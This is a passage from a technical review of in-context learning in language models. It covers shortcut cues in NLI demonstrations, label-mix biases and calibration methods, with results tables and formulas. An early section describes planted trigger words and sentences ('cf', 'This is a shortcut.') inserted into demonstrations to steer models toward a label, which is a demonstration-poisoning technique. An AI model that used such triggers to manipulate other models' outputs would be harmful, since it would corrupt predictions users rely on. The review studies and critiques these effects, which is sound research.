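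The planted features, called triggers, included letter strings such as "cf", symbols such as "&", common and rare words, whole sentences, and a switch to Shakespearean or biblical English. In the main experiments, each prompt had four demonstrations, and the trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." It came at the end of every demonstration that had the target label and at the end of test items that had the other label.

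The table averages the results over the three review datasets. Drops are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Drop, word trigger | Drop, sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 51% | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-2 large | 62% | 34 | 50 |
| OPT 1.3B | 88% | 10 | 30 |
| OPT 2.7B | 85% | 6 | 34 |
| OPT 6.7B | 90% | 9 | 31 |
| OPT 13B | 93% | 20 | 33 |

With the sentence trigger, GPT-2 large got only about 12% of the test items right. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have been giving most items the trigger's label. When Tang and colleagues added the triggers to the test items but kept the demonstrations clean, accuracy changed by less than four points, so the words themselves did little harm.

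Their results only partly support their best-known conclusion, that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. With the word trigger, OPT 13B lost about twice as much as any smaller OPT model, but the three smaller ones showed no trend with size. With the sentence trigger, all four OPT models lost nearly the same amount. GPT-2 large lost more than GPT-2 base, but GPT-2 base could hardly do the task in the first place. Comparing the two families contradicts the conclusion, because GPT-2 large lost the most despite being smaller than every OPT model.

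Tang and colleagues also claim the size effect for information extraction, where the model had to find a film director's name or a departure date in a sentence. They put the trigger on both sides of the correct answer in the demonstrations, then moved it to a different word in the test sentence. Averaged over two datasets and two kinds of trigger, the drop was about 9 points for the two smaller OPT models and about 5 for the two larger ones, so the larger models were less affected by the trigger on this task.

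On one set of film reviews, the drop was largest when the trigger came at the end of the text and smallest when its position varied at random. Repeating the trigger word increased the drop, and using more demonstrations generally reduced it. Choosing the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary data did not reduce the drop, so a developer who selects prompts that way would not notice the problem.

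In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in one demonstration caused a larger drop than a trigger in four. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models learn a correlation, because four consistent examples are better evidence for a rule than one. A model that copies the label of the demonstration most similar to the test item would need only one example with the trigger, but copying wouldn't explain why four caused a smaller drop.

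These triggers are unrealistic, because real labelled data doesn't have "cf" or "This is a shortcut." at the end of every positive review. It is also debatable whether a model that uses such a trigger is making a mistake, since the odd sentence has no apparent purpose in the prompt except to signal the label. Tang and colleagues concede that inserted words and sentences often look artificial to people, and they regard style as a more realistic test. Both the Shakespearean and the biblical style caused a noticeable drop in performance.

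Length is an even more ordinary cue. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) points out that research on demonstrations had largely ignored length, although it had long been a concern with fine-tuned NLI models.

### When a HANS construction predicts the label

The cues in *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are closer to what an NLI prompt might contain by accident. They are six of the HANS constructions that have both an entailed and a non-entailed version, such as a clause after "knew" (entailed) or "believed" (not entailed).

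To make a construction predict entailment, the researchers built prompts from eight entailed HANS pairs with that construction and eight non-entailed SNLI pairs. To make it predict non-entailment, they used non-entailed HANS pairs and entailed SNLI pairs instead. Every prompt had equal numbers of both labels, which rules out a simple preference for the more frequent one. The test set for each construction had 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs, all with that construction.

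A model that always followed the planted rule would give the same answer 2,000 times. Its accuracy would be 50% overall, with a gap of 100 points between the labels. The table shows this gap for each prompt, averaged over five random choices of demonstrations.

| Construction | GPT-3.5: no examples | GPT-3.5: planted entailment | GPT-3.5: planted non-entailment | GPT-4: no examples | GPT-4: planted entailment | GPT-4: planted non-entailment |
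|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative clause, words rearranged | 16 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative clause, words in sequence | 10 | 23 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 16 | 11 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause under a verb | 81 | 86 | 30 | 84 | 66 | 98 |
| Adverb | 85 | 92 | 39 | 29 | 39 | 5 |

GPT-4 came close to following the planted rule in only one case, when clauses under a verb predicted non-entailment. Its accuracy there was 51% and its gap 98 points, but it had already scored only 58%, with a gap of 84 points, without demonstrations. On the first four constructions, it scored between 95% and 100% without demonstrations, and the planted demonstrations almost eliminated any gap.

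GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead. Its accuracy on passives fell from 100% to 95% when passives in the demonstrations predicted non-entailment, and its gap on relative clauses with the words in sequence more than doubled when those clauses predicted entailment. Some of the planted rules also improved its answers. For example, demonstrations that pointed to non-entailment raised its accuracy on clauses under a verb from 59% to 78%. The model probably improved because it had been accepting nearly every hypothesis and the demonstrations led it to reject more of them, though the published gaps don't show which label it favoured.

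*DecodingTrust* offers another explanation, that the demonstrations sometimes help a model recognise the features that determine the label. This is plausible because every planted demonstration is also a correctly labelled example of the construction in the test. A model that sees eight correctly labelled sentences of the form "The artists that supported the senators shouted" gets useful instruction along with the misleading pattern.

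A model may also do well on HANS without working out whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Every pair from the same template has the same label, so the model can match a demonstration's sentence pattern and copy its label. This is itself a shortcut, but using it never lowers a model's HANS score. Smith and colleagues prevented it in their test of Megatron-Turing by using only demonstrations from templates other than the test pair's. In the *DecodingTrust* test, half the test pairs have the same construction and label as the planted demonstrations, so the link between construction and label that helps the model on that half may mislead it on the other.

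The test compares prompts that contain the planted rule with prompts that have no demonstrations, so it mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of having any examples. Sixteen HANS pairs with the same construction, eight for each label, would be a cleaner baseline. Because the contrasting examples come from SNLI, the model could tell the two groups apart by vocabulary or style. It may have learned that short sentences about senators and lawyers are entailed, without noticing the construction.

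### Demonstrations that fit two rules

An accidental shortcut usually leaves the prompt ambiguous. If every entailed example has full word overlap and no other example does, "answer by entailment" and "answer by overlap" both fit every example. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule a model picks.

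They used two versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt had 16 MNLI examples, and the labels were just "1" and "0", with no description of the task. In eight examples, both features called for "1", and in the other eight both called for "0". The 1,200 test pairs were ones where the two features disagreed. For a feature h, the researchers measured

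h-accuracy = share of test pairs where the model's answer equals h(x).

There are only two possible answers, so the h-accuracies for the two features add up to 100%. The test pairs are balanced, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% for each feature. A preference for one label therefore can't be mistaken for a preference for overlap, as it can with an ordinary HANS score.

The table shows the share of test pairs on which the model followed the shallow feature instead of entailment. In the columns marked "told to", the prompt also included an instruction to use the shallow feature.

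| Shallow feature | davinci | davinci, told to | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002, told to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 85.7% | 28.7% | 70.7% |
| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1% | 78.9% | 39.5% | 80.8% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 63.2% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Hypothesis length | 52.3% | 51.2% | 27.3% | 34.1% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 48.0% | 34.7% | 63.4% |

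Davinci mostly relied on genre or word overlap, while text-davinci-002 favoured entailment in all five comparisons. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning could have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, which may explain the difference. If so, it may have recognised NLI from the format of the examples rather than worked out the rule from them. Davinci's choices probably also reflect how hard the features are to detect, since it is much easier to tell a government report from a phone call than to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

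The instructions in the table told the models to do the opposite of what most users want, but they show how far an instruction can shift which feature a model uses. They had little effect on davinci. They made text-davinci-002 switch to genre or negation, but could not steer either model towards word overlap. Si and colleagues found that the use of features unrelated to meaning, such as overlap and length, was hard to influence by any method.

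They also tried to steer the models towards the intended label, and averaged the results over NLI, question answering and toxic comment detection. An instruction made text-davinci-002 follow the intended label on 12.2 percentage points more of the test items, but davinci on only 1.6 points more. Replacing half the demonstrations with examples that fit only the intended rule added 9.4 points for text-davinci-002 and 12.9 for davinci. Changing the examples therefore worked far better than explaining the task for davinci, the base model, but it still followed the intended label only about 52% of the time.

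### Prompts that weaken a shortcut

If a model relies on overlap because of its training, demonstrations might teach it something else. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried this with ChatGPT on 1,000 HANS pairs in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*. Without demonstrations, ChatGPT was 26 points less accurate on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones, so it can't have learned the shortcut from the prompt. Sun and colleagues attribute the shortcut to instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. They think models learn to associate a task, a feature and a label, such as NLI, word overlap and "entailment", and that removing the signs of the task or the usual label words might keep the association from taking effect.

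They therefore dropped the task description and replaced "Yes" and "No" with arbitrary codes such as "A4" and "B6". With few demonstrations, the model then had too little information about the task, so they used two compromises to restore some of it. "Mixed prompts" describe the task only in the first demonstration. "Mixed labels" alternate between codes and ordinary words, so that "Yes", "True", "A4" and "7X" all stand for entailment.

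Each cell below gives the overall accuracy, then how many points lower the accuracy was on non-entailed pairs.

| Prompt | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description, ordinary labels | 72.4% / 20 | 72.9% / 23 | 72.4% / 23 | 72.7% / 27 |
| No description, codes | 52.8% / none | 59.1% / 2 | 62.3% / 3 | 68.9% / 2 |
| Mixed prompts | 73.7% / none | 71.1% / 1 | 70.6% / none | 73.3% / 7 |
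| Mixed labels | 53.2% / none | 69.0% / none | 68.3% / none | 74.2% / none |

Sun and colleagues conclude that both compromises effectively mitigate shortcut learning. The compromises removed most of the gap, but accuracy on HANS hardly improved and sometimes fell. With mixed prompts and four examples, ChatGPT made about as many errors as it did with the ordinary prompt, but most of them were no longer on non-entailed pairs. "None" covers any case where the model did better on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones, however large the difference.

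Mixed prompts look better on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but don't always mean the same thing. They narrowed the gap there and raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, though the test had only 300 pairs.

More examples also seemed to help. With ordinary labels and no task description, the HANS gap fell from 29 points with 16 examples to 2 with 64, and accuracy rose from 71% to 77%. But these examples came from HANS, so the improvement could come partly from examples that share the test pair's template. If each example is equally likely to come from any of HANS's 30 templates, the chance that at least one shares the test pair's template rises from about 42% with 16 examples to about 89% with 64. Checking this would require a test with examples from other templates.

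Sun and colleagues tried warning the model with an instruction to consider the actual meaning and not focus on word overlap. This helped little, and it lowered accuracy when the prompt had few demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues, who used ordinary MNLI demonstrations, concluded that few-shot prompting is not enough to overcome shortcuts.

### Newer models and the size effect

Nobody seems to have rerun any of these tests on models from 2025 or 2026, so there is no direct evidence on whether a current model would learn the rule about "not" from four examples. The closest evidence comes from other tasks with misleading demonstrations.

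Song and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Tang and colleagues, to support the view that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. They suggest this happens because larger models are better at learning new input-label mappings from demonstrations, including spurious ones. Results on a task called hindsight neglect fit this account. The model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the stakes. In the demonstrations, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, so looking at the outcome also gives the right answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), earlier models started near chance on this task and fell below it once their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Performance declined in the same way on a simple algebra task with similarly misleading examples.

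That decline has since disappeared. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that most of the newer models it tested were nearly perfect on both tasks, whether they reasoned briefly or at length. Both tasks had been public since at least 2023, so they may have been in the models' training data. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the size effect as a general law.

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger problem in current models, but they used a harsher test. Their demonstrations consistently follow a false rule, taken from or modelled on pseudoscience, and the final question asks for the true answer. The prompt doesn't say that the rule is false, though it contains hints, such as calling the rule someone's personal theory. The main measure is the reality rate, N_R / (N_R + N_C), where N_R is the number of answers that match reality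 and N_C is the number that match the false rule.

| Model | Reality rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% |

All six models often followed the demonstrations even when these contradicted facts the models had presumably learned. In tests on the Qwen3 base models, removing the demonstrations raised the reality rate by about 30 points on average, compared with about 8 for removing the statement of the rule. Size made little difference. From the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion one, the reality rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%, while accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from demonstrations rose from 45% to 72%. Li and colleagues call this inverse scaling, but the 3.5-point fall is small compared with the 27-point gain in accuracy.

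These results don't apply directly to shortcuts in NLI. When a cue is planted in the demonstrations, they are all still correct, so a model can follow them and still give the right answer. In the test by Li and colleagues, the demonstrations are false, and the model has to decide whether to follow them. Current models might fail that test and still ignore an irrelevant "not" in an NLI problem.

One established way to help models learn better from demonstrations is to fine-tune them on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols, much like the codes that Sun and colleagues used in prompts. The symbols force a model to use the examples instead of its habits, which helps if the habit is relying on word overlap. But Li and colleagues found that this kind of training could lower accuracy on their test by up to 15 points, because the models also became more likely to follow misleading examples. Mixing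 in training prompts where the demonstrated rule doesn't apply to the question raised accuracy on their test by about 9 points, averaged over four base models, and also improved performance on ordinary demonstrations.

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used a similar idea to train small networks from scratch to classify birds from image features. In the examples, the background usually matched the type of bird, but that pattern didn't hold in the training questions. The networks learned to resist the misleading background, but those trained only on this task didn't resist misleading cues in other tasks. Networks trained on a wide range of artificial tasks also resisted such cues in new tasks, most reliably when the new tasks were built in the same way as the training tasks.

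## How much does the mix of labels in the examples move the answers?

The mix of labels can move the answers by tens of percentage points or hardly at all, depending on the model, the label words, the order of the examples and the direction of the skew. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a language model judge whether answers to questions were acceptable. With three "Yes" examples and one "No" in the prompt, the model accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset, while people accepted 56.5%. With one "Yes" and three "No", the model accepted 58%.

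A skewed mix of labels in the prompt can shift a model's answers even if every example is labeled correctly and no word gives the label away. Researchers can correct part of this bias by adjusting the label scores, but the correction depends on how they estimate the bias, and it can also remove useful information.

### Frequent, recent and common answers

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced much of GPT-3's instability to three biases. Majority-label bias favours the most frequent label among the demonstrations. Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. Common-token bias favours answer words that were common in the pretraining text, so it can appear without any demonstrations.

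They measured the first two on SST-2, a balanced set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using four demonstrations and a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters. When one label outnumbered the other, the model heavily favoured it. But when three of the four demonstrations were positive and the last was negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative, so the position of the labels had more effect than their number. Reordering the same four demonstrations could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

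The same preferences appeared when the model had to complete facts such as "Obama was born in". It repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2% of the time, though repeating was right only 24.7% of the time. It overused the last two answers by 14 and 16 points, and the first two by about 8. As evidence of common-token bias, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories.

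These preferences mostly shifted the label probabilities without destroying the information in them. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive because it gave most of them a high positive probability. Raising the cut-off (the criterion, in signal-detection terms) from 50% to 68% would have made it right 94% of the time, so its sensitivity was high.

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) attributes majority-label bias to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. It argues that a label with fewer demonstrations gets too little total attention, and proposes amplifying what the model draws from that label's positions.

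### Two examples of one label on HANS

When Smith and colleagues tested Megatron-Turing on HANS, they varied the mix of labels in the examples. The model's probability of answering "non-entailment" rose rapidly with the share of examples that had that label. Accuracy was highest when the two labels alternated or came in random order, rather than in blocks.

When both of two demonstrations were "negative", which means entailed under the paper's naming, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73%. This is odd because two entailed examples should push the model towards "entailment", which would help only if it had been giving that answer too rarely. The susceptibility to heuristics that Smith and colleagues found would make it give that answer too often. Their text may explain "positive" incorrectly, or the model's bias may have changed once it saw two examples. Overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which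 explanation is right.

Using more demonstrations together with a shifted threshold raised accuracy to 78.6%, a larger gain than the one from choosing the labels of two examples. This again suggests that the model could tell the pairs apart better than its raw answers indicated. The 30 template accuracies with 32 demonstrations average only about 75%, so they may come from a slightly different setting.

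### How lopsided must the examples be?

In the broadest test, the mix had little effect until it was extreme. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B on 197 two-label tasks, with eight demonstrations per prompt. Splits of 4:4, 5:3 and 6:2 between the two labels gave similar results. Performance fell and bias rose noticeably only at 7:1 or 8:0, and the instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the mix. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, likewise found weaker majority-label effects in larger and instruction-tuned models, in tests with four demonstrations on SST-2.

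However, I would not treat 6:2 as a safe limit. Reif and Schwartz averaged results over prompts that favoured one label and prompts that favoured the other, and they measured the strength of the bias but not its direction. Suppose a model answers "entailment" 70% of the time with balanced examples, 85% when the examples are skewed towards entailment and 55% when they are skewed against it. The skew moves its answers by 15 points each way, but the average distance from an even split is 20 points with both balanced and skewed examples, so the mix would seem to have no effect.

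Tests that record which way the answers shift are less reassuring. *BiasICL* (2025) found that the share of positive answers from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. The models were reading medical images, so the slope may not carry over to NLI.

Ahmad and colleagues tested a judge whose task is closer to NLI, because it compares one text with another. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, had to decide whether a generated answer about a video matched a reference answer. They changed the four demonstrations but kept the generated answers the same. The table shows the judge's acceptance rate minus the human annotators' rate, on 200 answers from each of two datasets.

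| "Yes" to "No" examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +1.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 2 to 2, first set | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 to 2, second set | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 to 1 | +29.5 | +19.5 |

On NExT-QA, the prompt with three "Yes" examples led to 66 false acceptances and only 7 false rejections. Its d′ is about 0.8, within the range of the other three prompts (0.4 to 0.9), but its criterion c is −1.1, compared with roughly −0.1 for the others. With this prompt, the judge told good answers from bad ones about as well as with the others, but it accepted far more of both.

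Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so examples skewed towards acceptance had more effect than examples skewed against it. Their results with balanced examples give this little support, since the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on NExT-QA and about the same number on MSVD-QA. They also used only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with three "Yes" labels had a different mix of question types, so the asymmetry may be partly due to those particular examples.

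Prompts often have an uneven mix of labels when experimenters draw examples at random. Eight random draws from a balanced two-label dataset give a split of 6:2 or worse about 29% of the time, and four draws give 3:1 or worse 62.5% of the time. With three labels and three draws, as in the HANS tests by Yuan and colleagues, only 22% of prompts would contain all three labels. The label mix could therefore have contributed to GPT-3.5-Turbo's shift towards "entailment" when it received examples.

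### When balanced examples don't help

Balancing the labels doesn't guarantee balanced answers, and some recent models' answers shift in the opposite direction from what majority-label and recency bias predict.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, varied the label words in tests of five models with eight or nine billion parameters on sentiment and safety data. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5 9B write from left to right, while the other three are diffusion models, which fill in an answer over several passes. With eight demonstrations in alternating order and the labels "yes" and "no", Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 answered "yes" to every item, while the diffusion models answered "yes" about half the time. With "true" and "false", the share of "true" answers ranged from 0% to 96% across the five models.

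Llama 3's results with "true" and "false" are especially hard to reconcile with the older account. When the prompt had an even number of examples, ten or more, the labels were balanced and the last one was "false", yet the model answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time. With an odd number, there was one extra "true" example, placed last, and the share of "true" answers fell to between 28% and 44%. Tan, Hou and colleagues (*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, 2025) also report an "anti-recency" bias in Qwen2.5 models, in which predictions shift away from recent labels.

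The label words themselves explain more. In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and word pair where the answers collapsed onto one label, the model already favored that label without demonstrations. But models favored the more common word in only 7 of the 14 pairs with a clear difference in frequency, so common-token bias in its original sense doesn't explain which label they favor either. The prompts used a sentence followed by "Answer:" and a label, with no question, so "yes" had no natural meaning. An NLI prompt that asks a clear question might avoid some of these collapses.

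Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) provide direct evidence from NLI in *RBCorr*. They tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on balanced samples of SNLI and MNLI, with the digits 0, 1 and 2 as labels. The models generally had a strong preference for "1", and Llama 3.1 8B never answered "2". The two demonstrations in the printed prompt have the labels 0 and 2, in that order, so neither majority-label bias nor recency bias can explain a preference for "1".

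It is less clear what the models preferred, because the paper's main text describes 1 as entailment but the printed prompt defines it as neutral. If the prompt is right, these models leaned away from "entailment", the answer that the lexical-overlap heuristic would favour. The preference could also be for the digit itself, regardless of its meaning. Reassigning the digits would test this.

### Calibration, step by step

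Calibration, as the word applies here, corrects the label probabilities for an estimated answer bias. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, contextual calibration, the experimenter makes the estimate with an input that has no content:

1. Keep the instructions and demonstrations, but replace the test item with "N/A". Record the probability of each label word, rescaled so that they add up to 1.
2. Run the real test item with the same prompt and record its label probabilities in the same way.
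3. Divide each probability from step 2 by the matching one from step 1, and choose the label with the highest result.

For a label y, test item x and prompt context C, the corrected score is

score(y) = p(y | x, C) / p(y | "N/A", C).

Suppose the model gives a sentence pair a probability of 0.60 for entailment and 0.40 for non-entailment, but gives 0.75 and 0.25 when "N/A" replaces the pair. Dividing the first probabilities by the second gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 and 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.33 and 0.67. The answer flips to non-entailment because the model gave entailment a lower probability for the real pair than for "N/A". The original method applies a softmax instead of rescaling, which gives 0.31 and 0.69 and the same answer.

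With two labels, calibration is equivalent to moving the cut-off. In the example, a pair needs an entailment probability above 0.75, instead of 0.50, to count as entailed. Calibration doesn't change the ranking of the pairs, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

The choice of empty input affects how much calibration helps. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" in place of the review, and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three stand-ins: "N/A", an empty string and the marker that some models use for a hidden word. The table below gives their accuracy on two NLI datasets, with each cell showing the figures before and after calibration. CB (CommitmentBank) has three labels.

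| Model and dataset | No examples | One | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 2.7B, RTE | 44.8 → 49.5% | 49.6 → 50.4% | 44.0 → 54.5% | 49.2 → 54.8% |
| GPT-3 175B, RTE | 57.8 → 57.8% | 62.9 → 62.8% | 58.7 → 60.4% | 66.2 → 65.5% |
| GPT-3 2.7B, CB | 44.6 → 50.0% | 33.8 → 33.0% | 43.5 → 54.2% | 43.9 → 53.0% |
| GPT-3 175B, CB | 30.4 → 48.2% | 50.9 → 51.8% | 45.2 → 60.7% | 59.6 → 65.0% |

With four examples, calibration helped a lot on CB and cut the large model's standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 19.4 to 6.7 points. On RTE, it always changed the large model's accuracy by less than two points. Either a constant preference for certain labels was not the main cause of the model's errors on RTE, or the empty inputs gave a poor estimate of that preference.

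### More realistic inputs

The input "N/A" can itself bias a model's answers. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that it tilted GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. They also found what they call domain-label bias, which empty inputs can't reveal. GPT-J assigned a probability of 0.95 to "hate" when given random words from a set of tweets, but didn't favour that label when given random English words.

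Their domain-context calibration therefore uses random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. The experimenter draws as many words as an average input contains, records the label probabilities, repeats this M = 20 times and divides by the average:

P̄(y | C) = (1/M) · Σⱼ P(y | random textⱼ, C)

ŷ = the label with the highest P(y | x, C) / P̄(y | C).

The NLI results are in macro-F1, the plain average of each label's F1 score. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, and the scores are averages over five random draws. WNLI has two labels, like RTE, and SICK has three, like CB.

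| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, RTE | 43.1 | 37.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, WNLI | 33.5 | 33.9 | 38.1 |
| GPT-J, CB | 24.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 |
| GPT-J, SICK | 25.6 | 41.1 | 41.4 |
| GPT-3 175B, RTE | 61.8 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| GPT-3 175B, CB | 53.7 | 49.0 | 51.1 |

GPT-J's gains from calibration don't show that it could do the task. On balanced data with two labels, always giving the same answer yields a macro-F1 of about 33, and random guessing yields about 50. Before calibration, GPT-J scored 33.5 on WNLI with every set of demonstrations, so it was probably giving one answer throughout. On RTE, domain-context calibration spread its answers more evenly and raised its score to 50.3, which is about what random guessing would get.

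For GPT-3, domain-context calibration did slightly worse than contextual calibration on RTE, and worse than no correction on CB. This is not very surprising, because NLI datasets showed the least domain-label bias of the task types that Fei and colleagues compared. The method made its large gains on tasks such as detecting hate speech.

The demonstrations are another source of realistic inputs. In leave-one-out calibration, Reif and Schwartz remove one demonstration from the prompt, present its text as the test item, and record the label probabilities. They repeat this for every demonstration. Removing it first is necessary because the model could otherwise copy the label from the prompt. They then average in two steps, within each label and then across labels:

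p̂(y) = (1/|Y|) · Σ_ℓ [ mean of p(y | xᵢ, C without i) over the examples i with label ℓ ].

Here |Y| is the number of labels. Suppose a prompt has three entailed examples, for which the model gives entailment probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and one non-entailed example, for which it gives 0.6. A simple average would be 0.75. The two-step average takes the mean for each label first, so it is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70, and the larger number of entailed examples doesn't inflate the estimate of the model's preference for entailment. The method then divides the model's scores by these averages, as contextual calibration does. It has nothing to average for a label with no examples, which is the case where a correction would matter most.

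The choice of stand-in also determines what a correction removes on HANS. If separate sets of random words fill the premise and the hypothesis, the two will share few words, so the estimate will capture a constant preference for one label but not the effect of word overlap. If the estimate comes from HANS pairs, the correction also removes the average effect of overlap. This could raise the HANS score of a model that relies on overlap, but also make that model answer "entailment" too rarely on ordinary pairs.

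### What remains after correction

Reif and Schwartz compared the methods on ten models and 279 tasks. They measured how unevenly a model performs across labels by dividing the standard deviation of its accuracies for each label by its overall accuracy. A model that always gives one of two equally common labels scores 1, and one that is equally accurate on both scores 0.

With two demonstrations or none, the Llama 2 models scored at least 0.6, and the base versions about 0.9. Eight demonstrations lowered the scores to around 0.4. For a model with 60% accuracy on a balanced two-label task, a score of 0.4 would mean roughly 84% accuracy on one label and 36% on the other. Instruction tuning made accuracy more even across labels, but it often moved the average label probabilities further from an even split.

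Contextual calibration made the bias in instruction-tuned models substantially worse, and domain-context calibration mostly failed to help them once the prompt had 8 or more demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz suspect that the inputs these methods use, such as "N/A" or strings of random words, are too unlike the well-formed text these models were tuned on. Leave-one-out calibration did much better with 8 or 16 demonstrations, though considerable unevenness remained. These results are averages over many kinds of task, so they don't show how well leave-one-out calibration works on NLI.

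Bhatt and Ivanova do give separate NLI results for three methods. Batch calibration subtracts each label's average score over the test items, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did. RBCorr does the same with a separate set of 100 labelled items, balanced across labels. The measure of bias is

bias = ½ · Σ |share of answers with label y − share of items with label y|.

Bias is 0 when the shares match and 0.67 when a model gives the same answer to every item in a balanced three-label set. Each cell shows accuracy, then bias, for Llama 3.1 8B.

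| Version and dataset | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, SNLI | 49.0% / 0.33 | 60.7% / 0.30 | 53.3% / 0.19 | 54.4% / 0.11 |
| Instruction-tuned, SNLI | 53.4% / 0.31 | 54.6% / 0.21 | 55.6% / 0.22 | 57.1% / 0.10 |
| Base, MNLI | 49.2% / 0.33 | 57.9% / 0.33 | 58.0% / 0.19 | 59.1% / 0.12 |
| Instruction-tuned, MNLI | 59.7% / 0.22 | 64.1% / 0.20 | 63.3% / 0.15 | 64.4% / 0.12 |

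Evening out the answers across labels improved accuracy, but it stayed below 65% everywhere, so most of the remaining errors have another cause. The most even answers were not always the most accurate. For example, on SNLI, contextual calibration gave the base model its best accuracy but hardly reduced its bias.

A correction also rarely carries over to a new setting, so a developer can't measure a model's preference once and reuse the result. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction from one prompt or model to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. Between datasets, it did so in 22% of cases. All these methods also need the scores of the label words, which many hosted models don't provide.

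Guo and Yuan show most clearly that calibration can restore balance without restoring accuracy. Batch calibration restored balance in all 45 collapsed conditions they tried to repair, but accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores carried no information about the test item once the constant preference was removed. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45.

### When a skewed mix is information

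Preferring the majority label is a mistake only if the mix of labels in the prompt doesn't reflect the items the model will label. HANS and the SNLI and MNLI samples used here are balanced, so a skewed prompt misleads the model about them. In practice, labels are often unbalanced. If a company checks whether its contracts entail a particular obligation, and one in ten does, then a prompt with one entailed example in ten gives the model accurate and useful information about how common entailment is.

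Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter:

odds of entailment given the pair = (strength of the evidence) × (odds of entailment beforehand).

Suppose a pair's wording is twice as likely if the answer is entailment as if it is not. With equal label frequencies, the odds of entailment are 2 to 1, and "entailment" is the better answer. If only one pair in ten is entailed, the same wording gives odds of 2 × 1/9, or a probability of 18%, and "non-entailment" is better.

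The calibration methods above aim to give every label the same score when the input contains no information, which suits a balanced test but not these contracts. If the true label frequencies are known, the experimenter can account for them by multiplying each corrected score by the frequency of its label. In the worked example, the corrected scores were 0.8 for entailment and 1.6 for non-entailment. If 80% of pairs are entailed, these become 0.64 and 0.32, and the answer changes back to "entailment".

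The judge's behaviour can be compared with this ideal. For a yes-or-no decision, the criterion that maximises accuracy is

c = ln(share of "No" / share of "Yes") / d′,

under the usual bell-curve assumptions. If three quarters of the answers really deserved a "Yes", the judge's best criterion on NExT-QA would have been about −1.3, not far from the −1.1 it showed after three "Yes" examples. By the same rule, three "No" examples should have moved it to about +1.2, but it stayed near −0.2. So the judge did not treat the examples consistently as evidence of how common each label was. Nor should it have relied much on four examples, which are a very small sample.

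The mix can also be informative about a single item. Some systems choose different demonstrations for each test pair, usually the labelled pairs most similar to it. If most of those are entailed, that may be evidence about the new pair, and an estimate of answer bias that ignores it would throw the evidence away. Tan and colleagues designed a method for this setting, based on how unexpected each demonstration's label is:

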